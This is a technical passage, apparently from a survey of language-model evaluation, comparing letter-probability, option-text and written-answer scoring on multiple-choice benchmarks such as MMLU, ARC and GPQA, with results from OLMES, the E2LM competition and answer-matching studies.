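In the follow-up study, Wang and colleagues compared how stable the most probable letters and the written answers are after reordering the options. They measured this by the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 2 if it picks each of four options equally often.

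| Model | Mismatch (%) | Accuracy, letter (%) | Accuracy, written (%) | Entropy, letter | Entropy, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 43.1 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Written answers were clearly more stable for the three models with a high mismatch, including when the researchers added typos or swapped words. For Mistral, the two methods were about equal. PriDe reduced the bias in the letters, but the written answers of Gemma and Llama 2 7B were still less biased than their corrected letters.

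Part of this stability may come from refusals, since a model that declines a question in every order is perfectly consistent. On the moral scenarios that Llama 2 7B always refused, its written answers had zero measured bias and zero accuracy.

Changing the options can also affect the accuracy of letters written by newer models. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation and Altered Answer Choices*, had models write a letter and then an explanation for 26 variants of each five-option medical question. GPT-4o got 85% of the original questions right, but only 73% right in every variant. On ARC Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72% to 7%. Some variants also drop options or add "none of the above", so the falls are not all due to order. Requiring a correct answer on every variant is also a severe criterion,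 since a model with an independent 95% chance on each would get all 26 right only about 26% of the time.

### When a probability of 0.9 means right nine times in ten

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving its chosen letter a probability of 0.9 on 50 of them and 0.6 on the other 50. If it gets 45 of the first 50 right and 30 of the second, it is perfectly calibrated, with 75% accuracy. A second model gets the same questions right but gives its chosen letters probabilities of 0.99 on the first 50 and 0.9 on the second. Its accuracy is also 75%, but its probabilities are too high by 0.09 on the first 50 and by 0.30 on the second. The average of these gaps, 0.195, is its expected calibration error.

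Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests when the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples. The researchers would not expect good calibration if the options were hidden, because probability would be split among different wordings of the same answer. Calibration also got much worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

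Further training on human feedback made the probabilities far too extreme, but the researchers largely corrected this by dividing the logits by 2.5 before the softmax. In a two-option question, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. The division never changes which letter is most probable, so accuracy, which counts only the top letter, stays the same. Poor calibration matters when someone uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to let a model skip questions it is unsure about.

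OpenAI saw the same thing with GPT-4, whose letter probabilities on part of MMLU matched its accuracy closely before the later training and much less closely after it (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). How much the match worsens depends on the model and the test. On US medical licensing questions where GPT-4 gave its choice an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar average probability (*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, 2023).

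Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the question to free-text answers. They sampled many replies to each question, used a second model to group those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned in writing first were not.

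They attribute this to pretraining, which penalises miscalibration. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from its most probable answers would lower its training loss, so training should correct this. But the model can make the correction only if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to reach each answer. The researchers proved part of this argument and tested the rest by experiment.

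### Three arguments for probabilities in 2026

Some researchers still prefer probabilities for instruction-tuned models. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, wrote 1,500 three-option questions on graduate-level computational mathematics. They scored open models by the average log-likelihood per token of each option's text. They said this method needs no parsing, has no sampling noise, and depends less on the order of the options.

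They are right about parsing errors, as the string matcher with 55% accuracy shows. But a fine-tuned extractor removes nearly all of those errors, and letter scoring has a similar problem when the evaluator reads the probabilities at the wrong token.

Sampling also adds noise, but always choosing the most probable token mostly removes it, and Raimondi and colleagues used that setting for the closed models in their study. Scores still vary with the wording of the prompt, and the evidence is divided on which method is steadier. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, put 1,800 MMLU questions to Llama 3.1 8B under prompts that assigned it different personas, such as "You are a migrant". The standard deviation of its accuracy averaged 1.3 points with log-likelihoods of the letters and 2.0 points with written answers. The follow-up study by Wang and colleagues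 found written answers steadier, but it counted changes in individual answers and used models that often failed to begin with a letter. Neither result shows which score is closer to what the model can do.

The argument about order holds only for some kinds of probability scoring. Raimondi and colleagues seem to have left the options out of the prompt. If so, the order of the options can't affect the scores, but the model also can't compare the options, as on ARC Challenge. The argument is wrong for letter scoring, as the results for LLaMA-30B show.

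The study also mixes methods. Token probabilities weren't available for the closed models, so those models had to write a label inside a tag, and any reply in another format counted as wrong. The best open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, scored 89.4%, close to GPT-5's 90.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90.9%. The researchers take the results as a sign that open models are catching up, which may be true, but comparing option-text scoring with written labels can't reliably measure a gap of one or two points.

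### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The probability of a letter straight after the question then describes a guess that the model never makes in normal use. Its real chance of answering $a$ is a sum over all the lines of reasoning $r$ it might write:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

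Suppose a chat model gives C a probability of 0.4 and B 0.3 immediately after the question, but eight of ten sampled lines of reasoning end in B. Letter scoring records C, but a user would usually see B. There are far too many possible lines of reasoning to add up their probabilities, so an evaluator has to sample some, which is generative evaluation. Reading the letter probabilities after one finished line of reasoning doesn't help much either, because nearly all the probability is usually on the letter the reasoning reached.

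The results of Nakkiran and colleagues fit this account. A model can't predict its own answer well before it has worked out the problem, so its early probabilities are a poor guide to its final ones.

Letter scoring misses more of a model's ability when the model gains more from reasoning. In 2023, models often gained little. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 67.2% on MMLU without step-by-step reasoning and 66.8% with it. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka asked for an explanation before the answer, GPT-4 gained 5.3 points on high-school chemistry, but InstructGPT lost points on all five tests. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason, so letter scoring now misses much more of what these models can do.

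Laboratories now generally score chat and reasoning models on the answer the model writes, and let it reason for as long as it needs before it names a letter.

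## Pretraining checkpoints: where probability scoring is the better instrument

During pretraining, the long first phase in which a model only learns to predict the next token, developers test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. They use the results to decide whether to continue a run, change its data or drop an architecture. Written answers suit a finished chat model, but a checkpoint is a base model, so its written answers may be a poor guide to what it has learned. Asking it to reason in writing doesn't help either. In MMLU experiments by Gu and colleagues, step-by-step prompts raised the scores of instruction-tuned models but tended to lower those of base models slightly.

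### Subject knowledge before letters

Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), on MMLU throughout its training. For roughly the first 400 billion tokens, its letter score was no better than guessing, while option-text scoring already showed learning. Then the model began to pick up the lettered format, and its letter score overtook its option-text score, which levelled off. A developer with only option-text scores would have seen a model that had almost stopped improving.

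Finished base models of different strengths show the same pattern. These are accuracies in percent for eight of the 15 models behind OLMES:

| Model | ARC Challenge, letter | ARC Challenge, option text | MMLU, letter | MMLU, option text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1 | 31.4 | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 26.6 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.2 | 46.4 | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
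| StableLM2-1.6B | 50.6 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9 | 51.2 | 54.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 60.7 |

On ARC Challenge, eight of the 15 models score between 24.1% and 28.1% with letter scoring. The standard error at that level is about 1.3 points, so these scores are barely distinguishable from random guessing, let alone from each other. With option-text scoring, the same eight models range from 31.4% to 49.7%, and the larger Pythia scores 13 points higher than the smaller one.

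Gu and colleagues call these eight the weakest models, but StableLM2-1.6B ranks sixth from the bottom on average over all ten benchmarks and still gets 50.6% with letters, while models with four times as many parameters are at chance. So size alone doesn't determine when a model learns the format, and the training data probably matter too.

For Llama3-70B, the strongest model, option-text scoring is the worse method, as in Borchmann's runs. The exceptions are HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where it still gives the higher score. On HellaSwag, its lead shrinks from 18 points for Llama3-8B to 0.4 for Llama3-70B.

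### Keeping the better of two scores

No single method suits all 15 models, so OLMES has evaluators use both methods on every benchmark and report the higher score. A weak model gets credit for what it has learned, and a strong one isn't held back by a format that doesn't show it the other options. The rule also partly protects against a model's habit of always choosing the letter B, because its option-text score will usually be higher and will be the one reported.

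The rule was also stable when Gu and colleagues changed the wording of the prompt, replaced three of the five solved examples, or did both, for five models on three benchmarks. The average score over the four versions was never more than 1.4 points from the original, and the better method stayed the same in every case.

Taking each model's higher score can mean comparing scores from different methods. OLMo-7B-0424 is a newer version of OLMo-7B. On MMLU it scores 26.1 points higher with letter scoring and 1.9 points higher with option-text scoring. Under the OLMES rule it scores 13.9 points higher, because the rule uses the option-text score for the old model and the letter score for the new one. Ai2 announced the newer model as a 24-point improvement on MMLU. Most of that gain came from learning to use the letters. The gain in knowledge is hard to state because option-text scores tend to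 understate the progress of stronger models, but neither 24 nor 13.9 points measures it.

The same mixing can produce a false turning point in a single run. A curve that plots the higher of the two scores at each checkpoint follows the option-text score until the letter score overtakes it, then climbs more steeply. Someone reading only that curve could easily think a change in the data had sped up learning.

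Taking the higher of the two scores also overestimates accuracy slightly on average, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from chance. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If both methods had the same true accuracy and independent errors, the higher score would be about 1.2 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because both methods use the same questions and their errors are partly correlated.

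Developers can mostly avoid these problems by publishing both scores, as Gu and colleagues do in their appendix. Readers can then compare models on the same score and see when a model learned the format.

### Comparing two checkpoints question by question

Most changes during training are small, so developers also need to know which differences are noise. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026) introduces software that extends OLMES to this everyday work. The software reports each score with a standard error and a minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference the test can reliably tell from noise. It also compares two checkpoints' answers question by question.

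This second feature can matter a lot. Suppose one checkpoint gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and the next gets 615. If we treat these as two separate results, the 1.5-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it could easily be chance. But suppose the new checkpoint gained 25 questions and lost 10. If each of those 35 changes were equally likely to go either way, the net gain would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the improvement is probably real. If the new checkpoint had instead gained 115 questions and lost 100, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the same net gain could easily be chance.

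### A competition to test models early in training

Small models trained for a short time are the hardest to evaluate. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) invited researchers to design tests of scientific knowledge that work in the first 200 billion tokens of training. The organisers, mostly from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), trained models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters for a trillion tokens each. Each size had two architectures, one with 32 layers and one with 16 wider layers. Participants received the checkpoints up to 200 billion tokens, and the organisers kept the later ones hidden.

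With letter scoring on MMLU, the curves of these models were mostly noise, and larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones until one of the 3-billion-parameter models pulled ahead at around 180 billion tokens. The organisers' baseline, a version of MMLU with option-text scoring called MMLU-var, ranked the models by size and also separated the two architectures within a size.

The organisers also considered a simpler measure, the average negative log-likelihood per token on held-out text (the logarithm of perplexity). They compared a model trained only on web pages with one trained on a mixture rich in science, mathematics and code. On educational web text, the two had similar losses early in training. On the other datasets, the gap between them was often larger than the total drop in loss during training, apparently because those texts were unlike anything the web-only model had seen.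 A lower loss on one dataset also didn't necessarily mean a better score on the matching benchmark.

An entry consisted of questions and a scoring rule, and the organisers graded it on three things:

- **Signal quality (50%).** Half of this is the rank correlation between training time and score, which is 1 if every checkpoint beats the one before. The other half measures how well scores at nearby checkpoints correlate, so that smooth curves do better than jagged ones.
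- **Ranking consistency (10%).** For each size, the organisers noted which architecture had the higher average score between 100 and 200 billion tokens. The mark is the share of later checkpoints, up to a trillion tokens, at which the same architecture leads.
- **Scientific compliance (40%).** This is the average gap between a model trained on the science-rich mixture and one trained only on web pages.

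Here is how some existing tests did before the competition:

| Test | Total | Scientific compliance | Signal quality | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-var | 0.717 | 0.384 | 0.959 | 0.837 |
| ARC Easy | 0.655 | 0.394 | 0.832 | 0.822 |
| SciQ | 0.627 | 0.316 | 0.846 | 0.772 |
| HellaSwag | 0.590 | 0.000 | 0.992 | 0.936 |
| MMLU | 0.360 | 0.400 | 0.285 | 0.574 |

MMLU and MMLU-var contain the same questions and score almost the same on scientific compliance, but MMLU-var, which hides the answer options, scores more than three times as high on signal quality. HellaSwag produces the smoothest curves but doesn't distinguish the science-trained model from the web-trained one. SciQ, a set of science questions with supporting passages, is flawed because the right answer appears word for word in the prompt for 82% of its questions.

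### The winning metric

TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026) describes the results. Of 128 registered teams, 12 submitted a valid entry. The winning team, Morai, kept MMLU-var's prompts but replaced accuracy with a continuous score. For a question with $k$ wrong options,

$$s = \log P(a_{\text{right}} \mid q) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(a_j \mid q)$$

where the $a_j$ are the wrong options. Another team, Noor, subtracted only the log probability of the most probable wrong option, which it called the confidence margin. An example with invented numbers shows what both can detect:

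| Checkpoint | Right option | Wrong options | Correct? | Morai's score | Confidence margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.020 | 0.030, 0.010, 0.010 | no | 0.33 | −0.41 |
| Later | 0.028 | 0.030, 0.010, 0.010 | no | 0.66 | −0.07 |

Accuracy is zero at both checkpoints, although the right option has almost caught up. Both continuous scores show this progress. The confidence margin has the advantage of being positive exactly when the model gets the question right, whereas Morai's score can be positive for a wrong answer, as it is here. Morai's score would also rise by 0.77 if the probability of one absurd option fell from 0.010 to 0.001, even with no change in the choice between the two leading options.

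Morai's metric alone scored a total of 0.72, hardly more than the 0.717 that MMLU-var scored with plain accuracy. The larger gain came from keeping only the half of the questions where the probability of the right answer, averaged over six models, rose most between the first and last checkpoints. This filter raised the total to 0.801 and scientific compliance from 0.4 to 0.6.

Part of that gain is circular, because the filter keeps questions on which these models improved and the competition then rewards questions on which the same models improve. The filter also seems to have used only models trained on the science-rich mixture, so it would tend to favour questions that widen the gap to the web-only model. It is not known whether the selected questions work as well for other people's models. The team noted that the filter tends to drop questions with long answers.

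The entries don't quite support TII's conclusion that confidence-based metrics consistently beat accuracy. The Shaikespear team tried the per-token log-likelihood of the right answer, without comparing it with the wrong options. On MMLU-Pro this earned 0.63, against 0.75 for accuracy. A model that becomes more fluent may give higher probability to right and wrong answers alike, which would explain why subtracting the wrong answers' scores helps. The evidence that the prompt matters is stronger, since MMLU-Pro had earned only 0.243 in the organisers' own tests with its usual format, which shows the options.

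### Statements ranked by perplexity

*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on ten multiple-choice datasets, which contain 88,910 questions in total. About half the models are base models and half are instruction-tuned.

They tested each model in two ways. In the first, the model was given the question and lettered options and had to write the letter of the right answer. In the second, the researchers used another language model, gpt-oss-20b, to turn each option into a statement. For a question about the type of water formation formed by clouds, each statement begins "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" and ends with one of the options. The evaluator computes the tested model's perplexity on each full statement separately and counts the statement with the lowest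 perplexity as the model's choice.

The statement scores rose slowly with model size, stayed in a fairly narrow range, and hardly changed with instruction tuning. The prompted scores rose steeply, from below the statement scores in small models to well above them in large ones. They overtook the statement scores at a clearly smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

Bondielli and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what a model's probabilities favour and its ability to act on them. In their view, instruction tuning mainly trains the model to act on its probabilities and changes the probabilities themselves little. If so, a low prompted score is poor evidence that a small model or checkpoint lacks knowledge, which is consistent with the OLMES results.

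Their control experiment suggests a simpler explanation for the large models' flat curve. On 51 models, they scored each option by perplexity after a prompt that contained the question and all the options. These scores rose with size much as the prompted answers did, with no significant difference in slope. So probability scores can improve steeply with size if the options are in the prompt. The statement method hides the options, as option-text scoring does, and Borchmann's ARC results showed how much this lowers strong models' scores. Comparing the statement method with prompting therefore can't separate the effect of asking a model to answer from that of letting it compare the options.

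Each statement's perplexity also covers the words taken from the question, which can favour long options, as in OpenCompass's method. The researchers made no correction for common wordings. They did have language models check the statements. Two judged that 99% of a sample kept the original meaning, and one judged that all the statements had the same structure in 95% of the items. But a small difference in wording could still change a model's answer, because the perplexities of its first and second choices were usually almost equal.

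The prompted scores have limits too. The models wrote at most 15 tokens, and the researchers excluded models in reasoning mode, so the study didn't measure how far reasoning would widen the gap. The prompts contained no solved examples, which probably hurt the base models. Several of them often stopped without answering if the prompt ended in a space.

### Judging grammar

For some questions, the probability of a text is very close to what the researcher wants to know, even when the model can answer in writing. Grammar is the main example. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking the model questions about language. They tested three Flan-T5 models from Google, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family.

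Hu and Levy's four experiments covered predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judging one sentence at a time, and choosing the better of two sentences. For grammar, the direct method compares the probability of "Every child has studied" with that of "Every child have studied". The prompts instead ask whether a sentence is good English, yes or no, or which of two numbered sentences is better. Hu and Levy also read the answers to these prompts from probabilities, so both methods are forms of probability scoring. The methods differ in whether the model must report a judgement about a sentence or only assign it a probability.

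Direct measurement nearly always did best. The exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words better when the prompt included an instruction, and the larger OpenAI models, which did relatively well at choosing the plausible word with one kind of question. The further a prompt was from plain word prediction, the weaker its correlation with the direct measurement. Every model that scored above chance did better when asked about two sentences together than when asked about one.

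Hu and Levy conclude that a model's wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that it hasn't learned the grammar. Some linguists had inferred this kind of deficit from the answers of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. A higher probability for the grammatical sentence doesn't prove that a model has learned the grammar either, because the sentence's length or common words may explain the difference.

In one clear counterexample, a small test in Mandarin Chinese, the direct method chose the better sentence 60% of the time, while prompts that asked about the sentences reached 80%. Hu and Levy suggest that a model trained mostly on English may need some Chinese text before it can score a Chinese sentence properly. Their study used no solved examples or chat models, and its models are small or old by current standards. Prompted scores in Bondielli and colleagues' study improved steeply with model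 size, so prompting may lower a newer model's score much less.

### What an early score doesn't predict

An early score is useful if it leads to the right decision about the full training run. The competition gives mixed evidence that it does. With MMLU-var, the architecture that led between 100 and 200 billion tokens stayed ahead at every later checkpoint for the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models. For the 1-billion models, the early leader was ahead at only 51% of later checkpoints, about what chance would give. Two architectures of nearly equal quality would produce the same result, and then choosing the wrong one would matter little. But three pairs of models are too few to show how far early rankings can be trusted, and TII notes that nobody has tested whether they hold beyond 3 billion parameters.

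The best scoring rule also seems to change as an experiment approaches full size. *DataDecide* (2025) examined how well small training runs predict which pretraining data will be best for a larger model. In most small runs, the likelihood of the right answer, normalised by characters, predicted the best data at least as well as any other measure. Once the runs came within about a factor of ten of the full computing budget, accuracy and measures that penalise probability on the wrong answers tended to overtake it. A developer who uses one measure for a whole project may therefore be using the wrong one for part of it.

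Scores on knowledge tests are also weak predictors of how well a model will respond to open-ended requests after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a weak correlation between base models' accuracy on MMLU and similar tests and the results of their instruction-tuned versions on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

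Their alternative still uses probabilities. They collected pairs of responses to the same request, one that meets every criterion on a list and one of similar length that fails one to five of them. The score is the share of pairs in which the base model gives the good response a higher probability. It correlated strongly with the instruction-tuned versions' results, at 0.91 on a test of complex instructions. It also ranked Qwen3-4B above the larger Qwen2.5-7B, and the smaller model performed better after reinforcement learning.

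These results are promising, but most of the evidence is a correlation across models from different companies, each with its own post-training. A company that is good at pretraining may also be good at post-training, which would raise the correlation whatever the test measures. It is also unclear how much the method avoids the format problem. The formula compares the likelihoods of two whole responses, but in the set-up described, the responses appear in positions A and B after two solved examples, which looks more like letter scoring.

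Another option is to give each checkpoint a little post-training and test the result. *No Second Run* (2026) describes doing this with a 30-billion-parameter model. It reports that the base model's scores seemed to stagnate while its scores after light fine-tuning kept rising, so a team looking only at the base scores might have stopped a run that was still improving. The paper also warns against chasing the base score, because a team can raise it by mixing example conversations into pretraining too early, which reduces what post-training can add later.

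## MMLU-Pro and GPQA without the options: answer matching

Early checkpoints write too badly for their answers to be worth marking. Finished chat models write well, but evaluators still give them many multiple-choice tests because free text is hard to mark. Chandak, Goel and colleagues argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) that marking is no longer the obstacle, because recent models can compare a written answer with a reference answer about as reliably as people can. They tested this mainly on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions with high-quality answer labels.

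### Picking an answer and producing one

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all texts a model could write, and $\mathcal{A}_Q$ the set of those that correctly answer a question $Q$. A model that sees only the question writes a response $R$, and the evaluator has to decide whether

$$R \in \mathcal{A}_Q$$

For the question "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?", $\mathcal{A}_Q$ contains "carbon dioxide", "CO2" and every other correct wording, and there are too many of these to list.

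In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator shows the model one correct answer $a$ from $\mathcal{A}_Q$ along with wrong answers $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from outside the set, and marks the response right only if it is $a$. This makes marking easy, but the model only has to tell $a$ apart from the wrong answers, which it can do without being able to write a correct answer itself. It may know that the other options are false, or $a$ may look different from them.

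Checking one proposed answer is harder than choosing from a list. A model that could check any answer could pass any multiple-choice test by checking each option, while a model that chooses well may rely on the guarantee that one option is right. Producing an answer is usually harder still, but not always. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but checking whether two given networks differ in structure can be very hard.

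Chandak and colleagues compared the three tasks with Qwen models of various sizes on MMLU-Pro and MATH, a set of competition problems. The models scored about the same on checking answers as on producing them, and far lower on both than on multiple choice. Judged by multiple choice, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed close to mastering both tests, but even models with 32 billion parameters produced the right answer only about 60% of the time.

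### Options without the question

To see how often a model can pick the right option without seeing the question, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the answer options alone. They used each benchmark's training set where it had one. Otherwise they trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half.

| Test | Guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
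|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |

Some of the patterns are easy to see. In one MMLU-Pro question about which components a bacterial cell lacks, the right option lists six components and each of the nine wrong ones lists three. Other patterns remain after attempts to remove them. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to reduce such problems. Models did worse on it than on HellaSwag when simply prompted with the options, but after training, Qwen3-4B did better on it.

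The accuracies include lucky guesses. If a model recognises the right option on a share $s$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right, its accuracy is $s + (1-s)c$. Solving for $s$ gives about 19% on MMLU, 34% on MMLU-Pro and 66% on TruthfulQA. These shares are rough minimums, because a different classifier might find more patterns.

The experiment shows that right and wrong options in these files differ in ways a small model can learn. It is much weaker evidence about how a model behaves when it takes the test normally, because Qwen3-4B learned the patterns from labelled examples of the same benchmark. Without that training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can use a shortcut may also not use it when it sees the question.

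Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether model rankings come from shortcuts in the options. They used pairs of questions that have the same options but different answers. For example, one question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and its partner asks what increases moisture. Both offer "the sun" and "rain". A model that looks only at the options would answer both the same way and get at least one wrong. Balepur and Rudinger compared the models' ranks on such pairs with their ranks on the original questions and concluded that the rankings did not come mainly from shortcuts.

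Some success without the question also takes knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options and told them to use any strategy. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then read 180 of the models' reasoning traces on ARC questions. In some, the model tried to guess the missing question and answer it. The guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the final answer was right, against 9% when it was wrong. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of these questions in training, and written reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model reached its answer. Still, reconstructing a question from its options is quite different from noticing that one option is longer. Ordinary users don't list options, however, so models can't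 use this method to answer them.

### Marking a written answer against a reference

Answer matching removes the list. It works like this:

1. The evaluator drops questions that depend on their options or have several different right answers.
2. The model under test gets only the question. It may reason first, and it puts its final answer between two markers.
3. A second model, the matcher, gets the question, the reference answer and the final answer. The two match if the response contains at least as much information as the reference, in any wording. "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", for example. Numbers have to agree to within 1%.
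4. The matcher outputs 1 or 0, and the benchmark score is the average.

The matcher is instructed to compare two texts without considering whether the response is correct. Metrics that count shared words, such as ROUGE, do this badly when the wording differs.

One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Google's Gemma 3 27B, given only the question, applied the formula for the gas alone:

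$$\Delta S = nR\ln 2 = 0.5 \times 8.314 \times 0.693 \approx 2.89 \text{ J/K}$$

For numbers, the matcher divides the difference between the two values by their mean. Here that gives 2.89 / 1.445 = 2, an error of 200%, so the response scores zero.

With the ten options in the prompt, Gemma made the same calculation, found no option equal to its result and chose the nearest, 3.2 J/K. That was wrong too, but a model can sometimes earn a point this way after a faulty calculation. A model could also pick the right option on this question without knowing any physics, because it is "0" and the other nine all end in "J/K".

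Answer matching differs from the more familiar use of a second model as a judge, which is given the question and the response but no reference answer. Without a reference, the judge has to work out whether 2.89 is right, and it could easily make the same mistake as Gemma.

### Agreement on MATH

Chandak and colleagues compared several ways of marking with a ground truth, which is the verdict they treat as correct. For MATH this came from a rule-based program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal. They measured agreement with Scott's pi:

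$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

$P_o$ is the share of answers on which the two verdicts agree, and $p$ and $q$ are the shares that each method marks correct. $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if both methods marked answers correct at their average rate. A pi of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

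Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right and a marker accepts every answer. The marker is useless, but its verdicts are correct for 70% of answers. The average of the two rates, 0.7 and 1, is 0.85, so $P_e$ is 0.745 and pi is −0.18. Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, would be 0. Chandak and colleagues chose pi because kappa gives a higher score to a marker whose overall acceptance rate is wrong.

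These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH:

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Option-text scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Checking each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher | 0.98 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters agreed with the ground truth much better than a judge with 671 billion. In 85% of the disagreements between multiple choice and the ground truth, the model picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer when it wasn't shown the options. Checking each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often marked different questions correct.

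The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The matcher and the ground truth both grade the same written response, while the multiple-choice result comes from a new attempt at the question. Even two written attempts by the same model wouldn't always get the same grade, so multiple choice could not have reached an agreement of 1. MATH is also an easy test for matchers, since its answers are numbers or formulas. Option-text scoring did worst, perhaps because it leaves no room for written reasoning.

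### Grading by hand on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond

Two of the researchers graded the answers by hand because no program can check answers in ordinary language. They had DeepSeek V3 go through the 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions and pick out those that seemed answerable without options, about 5,500. They took 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and gave 200 each to GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. Each model answered all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, giving 792 responses on that benchmark. Both graders also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without its options and whether it had only one right answer. The final comparison used the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that passed both tests.

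On both tests, the larger recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the reference answer did clearly worse, and multiple choice did worse still. When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini acted as judges, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. The matcher's age also matters, since Llama 2 7B Chat, from 2023, agreed with the human graders only about as well as multiple choice did.

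The human graders, like the matcher, compared responses with the reference answer, although they also used web searches and calculators. The study is therefore strong evidence that matchers can do this comparison, but weaker evidence that their verdicts are correct, because a wrong reference answer would mislead both the graders and the matcher.

### Rankings and cost

A flawed test can still rank models correctly, so Chandak and colleagues compared how 17 models ranked under multiple choice and answer matching. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked higher when they had to write their answers. DeepSeek's R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro rankings, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell in the GPQA-Diamond rankings. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, to 60% for the best models, so the benchmark was less saturated than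 it had seemed. The rankings hardly changed when they used a different matcher.

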